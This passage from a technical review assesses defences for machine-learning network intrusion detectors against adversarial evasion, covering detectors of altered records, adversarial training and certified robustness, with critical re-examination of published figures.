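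Wang and colleagues compared MANDA with only one detector from image research, which they call Artifact. Feinman and colleagues developed it in 2017 and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It flags inputs that lie in sparsely populated regions of the data or about which the network is uncertain. Wang and colleagues dismissed detectors based on image processing, such as reducing colour depth, as inapplicable or ineffective for traffic, without testing any. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each method caught while wrongly flagging 5% of clean records. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD.

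| Method | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANDA, manifold score only | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| MANDA, boundary score only | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| MANDA, both scores | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

The paper's headline claim is that MANDA detects 98.41% of adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the detailed results, that figure is for the manifold score alone against BIM, and the full system detected 95.93% of Carlini and Wagner's examples. The boundary score didn't help at this threshold, since the manifold score alone did slightly better than the full system against all three attacks.

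Artifact also gives a rare direct comparison between images and traffic. At the same 5% false-positive rate, it caught about 53% of FGSM examples, 75% of BIM examples and 68% of Carlini and Wagner examples on MNIST. On traffic, it caught 13% to 28%. Differences between the networks and attack settings may explain part of the gap, but the image detector was clearly much less effective on traffic. MANDA worked on both, and caught 89% to 99% on MNIST with an added autoencoder to condense the images.

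Artifact's decline barely shows in a common summary measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean input. For these attacks, Artifact's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95 on images and between 0.90 and 0.91 on traffic. Artifact would catch more than 96% of the adversarial records if operators accepted false alarms on 15% of clean traffic, and its failure appears only at the lower false-positive rate.

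Wang and colleagues also tested a detector trained on CICIDS2017 to recognise many kinds of attack. Here they reported how many clean records each method had to flag in order to catch 95% of the adversarial examples:

| Method | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANDA, manifold score only | 9.1% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| MANDA, boundary score only | 82.8% | 82.7% | 18.6% |
| MANDA, both scores | 6.7% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
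| Artifact | 41.9% | 43.9% | 65.3% |

Combining the scores helped on this dataset, even though the boundary score was almost useless on its own. Wang and colleagues explain that the distances between classes vary, so the same amount of noise can push one record across a boundary but barely move another. The boundary score worked much better when they trained a separate detector for each attack type.

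### Did the attacker adapt to MANDA?

The 2021 version assumed that the attacker knew nothing about MANDA. The later version added an attacker who knows about the boundary check and looks for examples that the intrusion detector misclassifies with high confidence, far from the boundary. As the required confidence rose, the boundary score's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.90, but the full system's AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.98. A more confident misclassification differs more from the manifold model's output, so evading the boundary check made the manifold check more effective.

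This test did not attack the manifold score, which is the stronger component. The manifold model is in effect a second classifier, and an attacker who knew about it could search for a record that both classifiers label harmless. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors took a similar approach, and nothing in MANDA's design obviously prevents it. An attacker without access to the manifold model could build a similar one from public data.

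Wang and colleagues argue that such a record would no longer be an attack. They assume that an adversarial example must keep the essential properties of its true class, so a record close to harmless traffic and far from malicious traffic is harmless. This assumption is doubtful for network data, because the numbers in a record don't fully determine what the packets do. In Biggio, Fumera and Roli's poisoning test, a working intrusion and a harmless shuffle of its bytes had identical byte counts. The 5% limit on changes also favours MANDA, since it keeps altered records close to the originals.

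In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues let the attacker change only six features of 200 denial-of-service records, and 51 of the altered records evaded the detector. The successful changes included longer connections and fewer connections per second. A lower connection rate can weaken a denial-of-service attack, so some of these records may no longer describe an effective one.

MANDA's combined version also needs adversarial examples for training, because its logistic regression learns from both altered and clean records. Wang and colleagues criticise Artifact for a similar requirement. The manifold score doesn't need adversarial examples because its threshold comes from clean records alone, so it may be safer against unfamiliar attacks.

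### Several detectors and several signals

Debicha's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, places several detectors at different points in an intrusion detection system and combines their outputs. Each detector uses transfer learning, reusing what a neural network has learned for another task. Debicha tested this on NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, with intrusion detectors built as a single chain and as parallel parts. The thesis also covers a simpler detect-and-reject defence against examples transferred from a surrogate model, and another defence against botnet traffic in which the attack program updates dependent features after each change.

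Debicha concludes that detection is an efficient way to reduce the effect of adversarial attacks, though it makes the system more complex. In the tests of multiple detectors, the attacker had white-box knowledge of the intrusion detector. An attacker who knew about the added detectors would be a stronger test, but the thesis's abstract and chapter headings mention no attack aimed at them.

The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the detectors. Suppose three detectors each catch 80% of adversarial records, wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, and make their mistakes independently. If one alarm is enough, they catch 99.2% of adversarial records but flag 14.3% of clean ones. If two must agree, they catch 89.6% and flag 0.7%. Real detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. An attacker who knows all three can also design one record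 to evade all of them.

AMDS combines different signals instead. It runs six classifiers, including decision trees, boosted trees and a neural network, and calculates

suspicion = αH + βD + γA

H is the uncertainty of their combined prediction, D is their disagreement, and A is the record's distance from normal traffic. AMDS rescales each signal to between 0 and 1. The distance measure accounts for the columns' different spreads and the correlations between them, so it suits flow records better than a plain distance. Olukola and Rahimi found that gradient attacks mainly caused disagreement, while adding a constant to every feature mainly increased the distance. AMDS uses the distance to estimate the type of attack and sets the weights α, β and γ to match.

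On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, AMDS reached an average AUC of 0.94 across seven attacks. It raised accuracy on a mixture of clean and altered records from 80.9% for the six classifiers alone to 84.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean records from 98.3% to 96.3%. All of the gain came from two attacks that added random noise or a constant offset to the features. Against the gradient attacks, AMDS was on average 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the classifiers alone. Olukola and Rahimi describe no step that keeps the altered records valid, and adding an offset to every feature will usually break domain constraints. On another dataset, UNSW-NB15, accuracy was 52.7% with AMDS and 52.9% without it.

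The results at the system's working threshold cast doubt on the AUC. Olukola and Rahimi set this threshold to flag 10% of clean records, but it reportedly caught only 2.4% of FGSM examples and 1.8% of PGD examples. Flagging 10% of records at random would have caught about 10% of them. With 2.4% detection at a 10% false-positive rate, the AUC could be at most 0.1 × 0.024 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, but the paper reports 0.94 for FGSM. Either the threshold flagged far fewer clean records in this test or the two results come from different scores. One possible cause is the system's fast first stage, which accepts a record without calculating the suspicion score if the classifiers are confident and largely agree.

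Olukola and Rahimi tested two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of AMDS. Neither lowered the suspicion score, and the stronger one fooled the system only 4.2% of the time. They suggest that the three signals may be hard to reduce together. But the classifiers without AMDS did slightly better against the same attack, with 95.8% accuracy compared with 94.4%, so the result is weak evidence that AMDS helps. The adaptive attacks were probably badly designed, because they did worse than the ordinary attacks, which succeeded more than 50% of the time in most cases. Olukola and Rahimi caution that a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

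### How many of the alarms would be real?

Even a detector that no attacker can evade may be impractical if harmless traffic sets it off too often. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is malicious, largely decides this. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day and 0.1% of them are malicious. That makes 10,000 malicious flows and 9,990,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 9,000 true alarms and 99,900 false alarms. The share of real alarms is

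9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900) = 8.3%

At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take 1,815 hours, or a full working day for about 227 analysts. McCarthy and colleagues similarly warn that the volume of network traffic could quickly overwhelm people asked to review suspicious inputs.

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
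|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | Needed for half the alarms to be real | about 9,000 | 50% |
| 1% | The example above | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| 5% | Feature squeezing on images, MANDA | 499,500 | 1.8% |
| 10% | AMDS | 999,000 | 0.9% |

Feature squeezing's false-positive rate of 4% to 8% on images may be acceptable for an application that can ask the user for another photograph. If a network with about 10 million harmless flows a day blocked 5% of them, it would break about half a million connections. If it only raised alarms, operators would have to find the real attacks among that many false alarms.

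False alarms are an even bigger problem for a detector of adversarial examples, because only some malicious flows will be adversarial. Suppose one malicious flow in a hundred is adversarial, or 100 flows a day. At the rates from its NSL-KDD test against Carlini and Wagner's attack, MANDA would catch 96 of them and wrongly flag about 500,000 other flows, so roughly one alarm in 5,200 would be real. At the same rates, about 95% of the alarms in the test itself would have been real, because half of the test records were adversarial.

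MANDA takes about 0.26 milliseconds per record, fast enough for one computer to check 10 million flows in about 43 minutes. The system could send flagged flows to a slower automatic check instead of a person, or raise one alarm for many suspicious flows from the same machine. Grouping helps if false alarms are scattered at random, but an unusual harmless program may trigger the detector every time it runs. To judge whether such a system is practical, operators would need its detection rate at false-positive rates near 0.1%, but Wang and colleagues tabulate detection rates only at 5% and 15%, and Olukola and Rahimi set their threshold at 10%.

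## Does adversarial training carry over?

Adversarial training teaches a model with attacked inputs, which can be pictures, sentences or flow records. It doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels or on how a picture looks to a person. It has also withstood adaptive attacks on images better than cleaning inputs or detecting attacked ones. It is therefore the strongest candidate for protecting network detectors, and it has worked very well in some tests on botnet traffic. But it did not make a malware detector more robust when the training examples were of the wrong kind, and it sometimes caused so many false alarms that the model became useless.

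### What the training attack should cover

The inner search in adversarial training looks for the most damaging change within a set of allowed changes. For images, this set is usually an ε-ball, which contains every input whose values all lie within ε of the original. For traffic, the set should cover the changes a real attacker can make, which an ε-ball matches poorly.

Consider a detector that reads only two features, packet count and total bytes, scaled so that 1 means 100 packets or 100,000 bytes. A malicious flow of 10 packets and 6,000 bytes becomes (0.10, 0.06). With ε = 0.05, the ball is a square covering 5 to 15 packets and 1,000 to 11,000 bytes. Suppose the attack needs all 10 of its packets, but the attacker can pad them or add others. Each packet must contain between 40 and 1,500 bytes.

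| Altered flow | Inside the square? | Can the attacker produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 packets, 7,000 bytes | Yes | Yes, by adding two 500-byte packets |
| 8 packets, 5,000 bytes | Yes | No, the attack needs 10 packets |
| 6 packets, 10,000 bytes | Yes | No, the mean would be 1,667 bytes per packet |
| 100 packets, 20,000 bytes | No | Yes, by adding 90 packets of about 156 bytes |

The attacker can't reach about three quarters of the square. Suppose the detector flags any flow with a mean packet size above 300 bytes. The original flow has a mean of 600. The inner search would return a flow of 15 packets and 1,000 bytes, a mean of 67, which the attacker can't produce. The lowest mean the attacker can reach inside the square is 413 bytes, which the detector still flags. But the 100-packet flow, which is 18ε from the original, has a mean of 200 and evades the detector.

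Training on the impossible record pushes the detector to flag flows with means as low as 67 bytes, including harmless ones. With such a simple rule, the lower threshold would also catch the 100-packet flow, so training on an impossible example can still be useful. But a neural network could change its output inside the square without changing its output for the 100-packet flow. Enlarging the square doesn't solve this, because at ε = 0.9 it would run from 0 to 100 packets and from 0 to 96,000 bytes, and the model would learn to classify many ordinary flows as malicious.

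McCarthy and colleagues point out that attacks such as FGSM, which change every feature, are unlikely to produce traffic that still works. Attacks that change only a few features are more likely to do so, but they do not guarantee it. A developer can generate many examples and keep the valid ones, which takes time, or use an attack that produces only valid examples.

FENCE, an attack by Chernikova and Oprea, takes the second approach. It groups features that depend on each other, such as the number of connections, bytes per connection and total bytes, into families. At each step it finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family. If a record has 20 connections of 500 bytes each and FENCE raises the number of connections to 25, it also raises the total from 10,000 to 12,500 bytes.

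Realistic attacks are slower than PGD, the repeated gradient attack, and someone has to write the rules for each kind of data. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that FENCE, a realistic attack, takes 0.95 seconds per example, while PGD takes 0.12. For Windows malware, the times were 45.3 and 0.002 seconds. Developers would save a lot of work if quickly generated, impossible examples could protect a model against realistic attacks.

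### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on text, botnet traffic and malware. In each case they trained one version of a model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both.

For text, they used a language model called DistilBERT to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news. The attack that takes less computation, DeepWordBug, misspells important words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. The table shows accuracy against PWWS, another synonym attack, which was not used to train either hardened version.

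| Dataset | No hardening | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler's synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped, but much less than training on synonyms, and quadrupling the number of misspelled examples didn't make up the difference. Training on misspellings lowered accuracy on unaltered tweets by 3.9 points, and training on synonyms lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews by 3.2 points. Both slightly raised accuracy on unaltered news.

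The botnet test used CTU-13, a dataset of real botnet and ordinary traffic from a Czech university. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to detect three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, using adversarial examples from either PGD or FENCE to harden them. All of the FENCE examples but none of the PGD examples satisfied the rules for valid traffic. They then attacked all the models with FENCE. The AUC in the table measures how well each model separates unaltered botnet records from harmless ones, where 50% is no better than guessing.

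| Botnet | Altered records detected, no hardening | After PGD or FENCE training | AUC, no hardening | AUC after PGD | AUC after FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 71.9% |

Training on impossible examples protected the models as well as training on realistic ones did, and it reduced AUC less. The PGD-trained models were also tested against a different attack from the one used in training. The Neris result is the most impressive, since the unhardened model missed every altered record. The paper's figures are inconsistent, and its text also mentions values between 95.3% and 99.7%, but these would still be large gains. The Rbot result is weaker evidence, because that model could barely distinguish unaltered botnet records from harmless ones.

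Dyrmishi and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for the botnet models. They measured detection under attack only on botnet records, so a model that flagged everything would also score 100%. The AUC rules out such a model for Neris, but it can stay high even when false alarms rise at the threshold operators use.

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a random forest on 24,222 features of Windows programs. They compared the realistic attack, AIMED, with PGD and MoEvA2. AIMED alters the program file itself and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. MoEvA2 is a genetic search that keeps the best of many random changes and combines them. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced the framework behind MoEvA2, which lets developers specify linear and non-linear rules for valid records.

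| Training examples | Examples that obey the rules | Accuracy, unaltered files | Accuracy on AIMED's malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.2% | 95.2% |

Only AIMED's own examples helped. Using 6,000 of the less compute-intensive examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. MoEvA2's failure matters for network detectors because it shows that training on rows that obey every known rule can be useless against changes to the real object. The 95.2% comes from testing the model on the same attack used in training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a different way of altering malware.

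### Why did the botnet result differ?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing how each attack changes a record. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They also measure what they call aggressiveness, which is the length of the change divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants.

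In the botnet test, PGD and FENCE moved records in nearly the same direction, with a similarity between 0.88 and 0.97. Both changed the number of bytes sent through port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic, more than any other feature. PGD's other changes were small and may have broken the rules without affecting what the model learned. In the malware test, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED's aggressiveness was 42.26, compared with 0.02 for PGD.

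This explanation fits malware well but is incomplete. On film reviews, misspelling and synonym attacks had a similarity of 0.89, slightly higher than PGD and FENCE had on Neris, yet training on misspellings only partly protected the text model against synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler's synonym examples covering more of the model's internal space than DeepWordBug's misspellings. The botnet attacks also differed in aggressiveness, as FENCE moved records on Neris about four times as far as PGD, relative to the same distance.

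The training methods also differed. The neural networks for botnet detection received new adversarial examples throughout training. The random forest was retrained on a fixed set, and its PGD examples came from a separate neural network because a random forest has no usable gradient. Some of the difference between the botnet and malware results may therefore come from the model or the training method.

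### Testing within the rules of the data

FENCE relies on gradients, so a model could in principle resist it by making the gradient useless. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests models with an attack that doesn't depend on gradients alone. The benchmark covers more than 200 models on five tasks, including botnet detection on CTU-13 data. In the botnet task, an attacker can change 432 of the 756 features, subject to 360 rules. For example, the attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes.

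The attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), first runs a version of PGD that penalises broken rules and moves records back towards valid values. It then runs a slower genetic search on the records that the gradient attack failed to disguise. In an earlier version with two gradient attacks, described in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), the search contributed most of the valid adversarial examples (65.5%), and the gradient attacks contributed 17.3% and 15.1%. More gradient steps do not replace the search, since raising the number from 5 to 100 in a test on phishing addresses in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lowered one model's robust accuracy only from 11.4% to 8.3%.

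The table shows botnet results for five neural network designs before and after adversarial training. The published "accuracy" figures match the share of botnet records detected, so the table describes them that way.

| Model | Unaltered botnet records detected | Altered botnet records detected | Alarms that were real, unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% → 95.3% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 98.2% → 98.2% |
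| RLN | 97.8% → 97.3% | 94.1% → 97.1% | 81.9% → 90.4% |
| VIME | 95.1% → 95.1% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 99.7% → 99.7% |
| STG | 95.3% → 95.1% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 98.2% → 99.2% |
| TabNet | 96.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 95.8% → 50.0% |

Adversarial training clearly made VIME robust, with no visible downside. This supports the botnet finding of Dyrmishi and colleagues with a broader attack. TabNet, however, detected almost no botnets after the training. Three other models were already robust without it and had little to gain, so a good score after adversarial training isn't always due to the training.

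False alarms didn't rise in the four models that still worked. RLN's fell from about 0.16% to 0.08% of harmless records, if the published rates refer to the full test set of 55,000 records. That is low enough to be practical on some networks. But false alarms could rise when synthetic records were added to the training data. With records from one generator, adversarial training raised STG's false alarms from about 11% to 57% of harmless traffic, while the model still detected 98.3% of unaltered botnet records. Simonetto and colleagues' main results exclude models whose performance collapsed.

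In their phishing task, a robust accuracy score can easily hide a rise in false alarms. Adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, and its detection rate for unaltered phishing addresses rose from 93.7% to 99.4%. But the detailed results imply that the share of legitimate addresses flagged as phishing also rose, from about 4.5% to 59%. Robust accuracy counts only phishing addresses, so the model could improve its score by labelling almost every address as phishing.

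The benchmark also tests whether protection lasts when the attacker can make larger changes. It usually limits changes to a Euclidean length of 0.5. At ten times that limit, the TabNet phishing model that had received only adversarial training fell to 0% robust accuracy, while a version also trained on synthetic records stayed above 40%. Adversarial training with one limit therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model from an attacker who can exceed it.

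In models without adversarial training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. A developer who chooses a model by its PGD score may therefore pick the wrong one. One example in their paper also uses CAA for adversarial training, so at least some of the benchmark's scores may measure resistance to an attack the model was trained on.

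### Generated examples and layer-by-layer training

A developer can also train on examples from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Usama and colleagues used GANs for both attack and defence in a 2019 conference paper on intrusion detection, cited in the survey *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019). Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with synthetic records from five generators, three of them GANs, and found that no generator was consistently the best. A much simpler method, which mixes the features of two records from the same class, gave the most robust model in 7 of 20 combinations of task and network design.

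Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, add a measure of each layer's sensitivity to adversarial training. For layer l, the score is the average over records of

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where h(x) and h(x′) are the layer's outputs for the original and altered records. Training adds 0.3 × w × score to the loss for each layer and adjusts the weight w along with the rest of the model. The idea is to put more pressure on the layers that attacks disturb most.

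On UNSW-NB15, the results were:

| Training | Unaltered records | FGSM | PGD | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial, with layer weights | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered traffic, which was 95.0%. In all three cases, about 95% of the alarms on this traffic were real, though that share would be lower on a network where nearly all traffic is harmless. Under attack, even the best version classified only about a third of records correctly, whereas random guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right.

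The PGD test was also weak. Its budget allowed each feature to change by 0.3, but ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature only 0.1 from its random starting point. FGSM, which takes one step of 0.3, reduced the accuracy of both adversarially trained models more than PGD did. Robust accuracy within this budget is therefore at most 31.5%, not 33.2%, and a stronger attack could lower it further. The model had also trained on PGD with the same settings, and neither training nor testing enforced any rules for valid traffic.

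The layer weights are also a problem. They started at 1 and fell to about −19 for both layers. The formula used by Nasir and colleagues implies that this weakens protection, although they interpret it as stronger protection. At the final values, doubling the first layer's sensitivity would lower the loss by about 0.3 × 19.3 × 0.125 = 0.72, so this part of the training rewards the sensitivity it was meant to reduce. The gain of four to five points may come from other additions, such as the small classifiers that supervise each layer.

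### Good enough, or only good against known attacks?

Adversarial training can be worth using even if it doesn't stop every attack. It can make evasion harder without slowing the detector in use, and Nasir and colleagues measured the same 0.8 milliseconds per prediction for all three versions of their model. Training with PGD, which is available in standard software libraries, took the detector in the Neris test from complete failure against FENCE to almost complete success, with a very small loss in AUC. VIME's result shows that such gains can survive an attack that doesn't rely on gradients alone. Simonetto and colleagues call defences based on adversarial training the only reliable ones against evasion. They base this on how defences have performed against adaptive attacks, mainly on images, so it is a reason to try the method on traffic but doesn't prove that it works there.

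The objection is that the model learns to resist only the changes it has seen. The malware test supports this most clearly, because training the forest on examples that obeyed the rules did not help it against AIMED. Where protection seems to extend to a new attack, the reason may be that the two attacks make similar changes. Training on TextFooler's examples helped against PWWS, but both attacks replace words with synonyms. PGD and FENCE both disguised botnets mainly by changing traffic on the same port, so the training might not help against an attacker who disguised a botnet another way. Ennaji and colleagues note that research on network detectors has only partly addressed attackers who adapt to the defence.

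The disagreement therefore depends on how closely the training examples match what a real attacker would do. Defenders can check this with little computation if they have some realistic examples, from earlier attacks or from a slower tool. They can compare the direction and size of the changes in these examples with those in quickly generated ones, then harden a model on a small set of the quickly generated examples and attack it with the realistic ones. In the text and malware tests, using four times as many quickly generated examples brought no lasting improvement, so Dyrmishi and colleagues advise against using more computing time if a small trial fails.

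For network traffic, the evidence from realistic attacks is still weak. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no botnet attack that changed the traffic itself, so they used FENCE, which changes feature values and is designed so that an attacker could turn them back into traffic. Simonetto and colleagues also altered records rather than packets. The attack by Han and colleagues, which adds packets and delays to recorded traffic, would be a harder test of the 100% botnet result, because it doesn't start from the same gradients as PGD and the defender can't assume it would exploit the same port.

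## Can network detectors be given certified guarantees?

The results for adversarial training depend on which attacks the testers tried. A certificate removes this dependence, because it proves that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's classification of a given record. Changes outside the set may still succeed, so a certificate for network traffic is only useful if the set includes the changes attackers actually make.

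### Why image smoothing fits flow records badly

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. In the earlier image example, it certified a Euclidean radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25.

A developer who wanted to use it on flow records might first standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Take the earlier 2-second flow of 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, and let the attacker add five packets of 1,000 bytes within the same 2 seconds. The standard deviations here are invented:

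| Feature | Standard deviation | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.250 |
| Total bytes | 15,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 0.333 |
| Mean packet size | 300 | 600 | 733 | 0.444 |
| Bytes per second | 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 0.250 |

The square root of the sum of the squared changes is 0.66, so five small packets take the flow outside the certified radius. Four packets would have given 0.54.

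A few very large downloads in the training data would change this result by raising the standard deviations. If these rose to 1,000 packets, 1,000,000 bytes and 1,000,000 bytes per second, adding 100 packets of 600 bytes would move the record by only 0.12, which is within the radius that five added packets exceeded with the original data.

The noise also makes most copies break domain constraints, because it is drawn independently for each feature. With the standard deviations in the table, σ = 0.25 corresponds to 5 packets, 3,750 bytes and 75 bytes of mean size. An ordinary detector was not trained on such rows, so its predictions may vary widely between copies, which shrinks the radius.

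Yes-or-no fields fit even worse. If 1% of flows contain a certain TCP flag, the field's standard deviation is about 0.1, so switching the flag on moves the record by 10 standard deviations, or 17 times the radius. The attacker may need only one packet to do this. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive certificates for inputs that mix discrete and continuous parts. They developed the method for multimodal models, not network traffic, but flow records pose a similar mathematical problem.

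### BARS: different noise for each feature

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, a different group from the developers of MANDA, adapt the noise to the detector. Their method, boundary-adaptive randomised smoothing, has four steps:

1. Draw standard normal noise and multiply it by a separate weight wᵢ for each feature i.
2. Adjust the relative weights by gradient descent, leaving the detector unchanged. The search pulls misclassified noisy copies back towards the correct side of the decision boundary and pushes correctly classified ones towards it, so the copies gather near the boundary.
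3. Scale all the weights up or down together until the average certified radius on the training data stops growing.
4. For each new record, classify 100 noisy copies to choose a label and 10,000 more to find a lower bound p on that label's share. Abstain if p is below one half. Otherwise, certify every change δ that satisfies √Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ Φ⁻¹(p).

Each class of traffic gets its own weights. A second version also replaces the bell-shaped noise with other distributions. Its theorem is harder to apply because it compares the detector's output on the original record with its output on the altered record under different noise, which depends on the attacker's change. That change is unknown when the detector is in use, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a detector that always uses the same noise.

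Suppose a detector uses two features, with weights of 0.1 for packet size and 0.5 for duration, and p = 0.99. The certificate covers a change of up to 0.23 in packet size or up to 1.16 in duration, but not both by the full amount. BARS reports the average, 0.70, although a change of 0.3 in packet size alone is outside the certified region. Uneven weights also raise the average. Equal weights of about 0.22 would certify a region of the same area but give an average of only 0.52.

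Wang and colleagues tested three detectors. Kitsune flags traffic that its autoencoders reproduce badly, CADE flags traffic unlike any known class, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. They used recordings from a network of internet-connected devices for Kitsune and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for the other two. The paper's curves show certified accuracy, the share of records that are correctly classified and have an average radius above a given value. The table gives the mean of those radii, counting misclassified records as zero.

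| Detector | Traffic certified | Equal noise | BARS, weighted noise | BARS, other distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | Harmless (botnet dataset) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
| CADE | Harmless | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| CADE | SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ACID | Harmless | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 |
| ACID | FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
| ACID | Botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

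BARS gave larger average radii throughout, though the choice of measure may account for part of the gain. The radius for a single feature can also be much smaller than the average. For one flood attack that ACID detects, the average was 0.186, but the radius for the client's initial TCP window size was only 0.052.

The Kitsune result is more seriously limited because BARS doesn't certify records that Kitsune flags as abnormal. It guarantees only that harmless traffic will keep its harmless label. This protects against false alarms but not against evasion, where an attacker makes a malicious record look harmless. The certificates for known attacks in CADE and ACID are more relevant to evasion.

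BARS is fast enough for some networks. On one graphics processor, the weighted version took 30 seconds to certify 10,000 harmless records for the ACID detector. At that rate, 10 million records would take a little over eight hours. Kitsune took 14 seconds for 1,000 records, nearly five times as long per record.

Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on noisy copies and attacked it with changes of up to 0.2 per feature. With weighted noise, the success rate of PGD fell from 100% to 45%, but an attack that used a generative network still succeeded 85% of the time.

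A later paper, *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024), also gives each feature its own radius. It tries to enlarge the certified region by using more information about the smoothed classifier.

### Adding noise only where the attacker has control

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as ports, flags and the number of packets sent. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, these are 14 of the 25 features. The detectors are two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read each flow record as text. Li fine-tunes them on one clean and two noisy copies of each training record, then certifies each new record using 220 noisy copies.

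The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.25. The last column uses a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in every controllable feature at once. For 14 features, this radius is 0.05 × √14 = 0.187.

| Dataset | Model | Radius 0.05, clean training | Radius 0.05, noisy training | Longer radius, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
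| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% | 100% |

Training on noisy copies made the biggest difference, but no single training setup worked well on every dataset. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy at the shorter radius was only 4% and 10%. Doubling the number of noisy copies in training raised these figures to 76% and 69%, but lowered LLaMA3's result on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to 61%.

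The choice of features mattered less than a first comparison suggested. When Li added noise to every feature, LLaMA3's certified accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fell from 76% to 4%, but that model had been trained only on noise in the controllable features. A version trained on noise in every feature reached 57%. On HIKARI-2021, a model trained this way reached 99%, compared with 82% for Li's method. In another test, models trained on noise in every feature averaged 70% when Li certified the controllable features and 72% when Li certified randomly chosen ones. The best reason to choose the controllable features is therefore that they give the certificate a clearer meaning.

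Even so, the certificate can fail to cover realistic attacks. It covers changes to the controllable features only if every other feature stays exactly the same, including the average gap between packets in both directions. An attacker who adds packets usually changes this gap too, so the certificate may not cover the altered flow even if its controllable features have barely changed.

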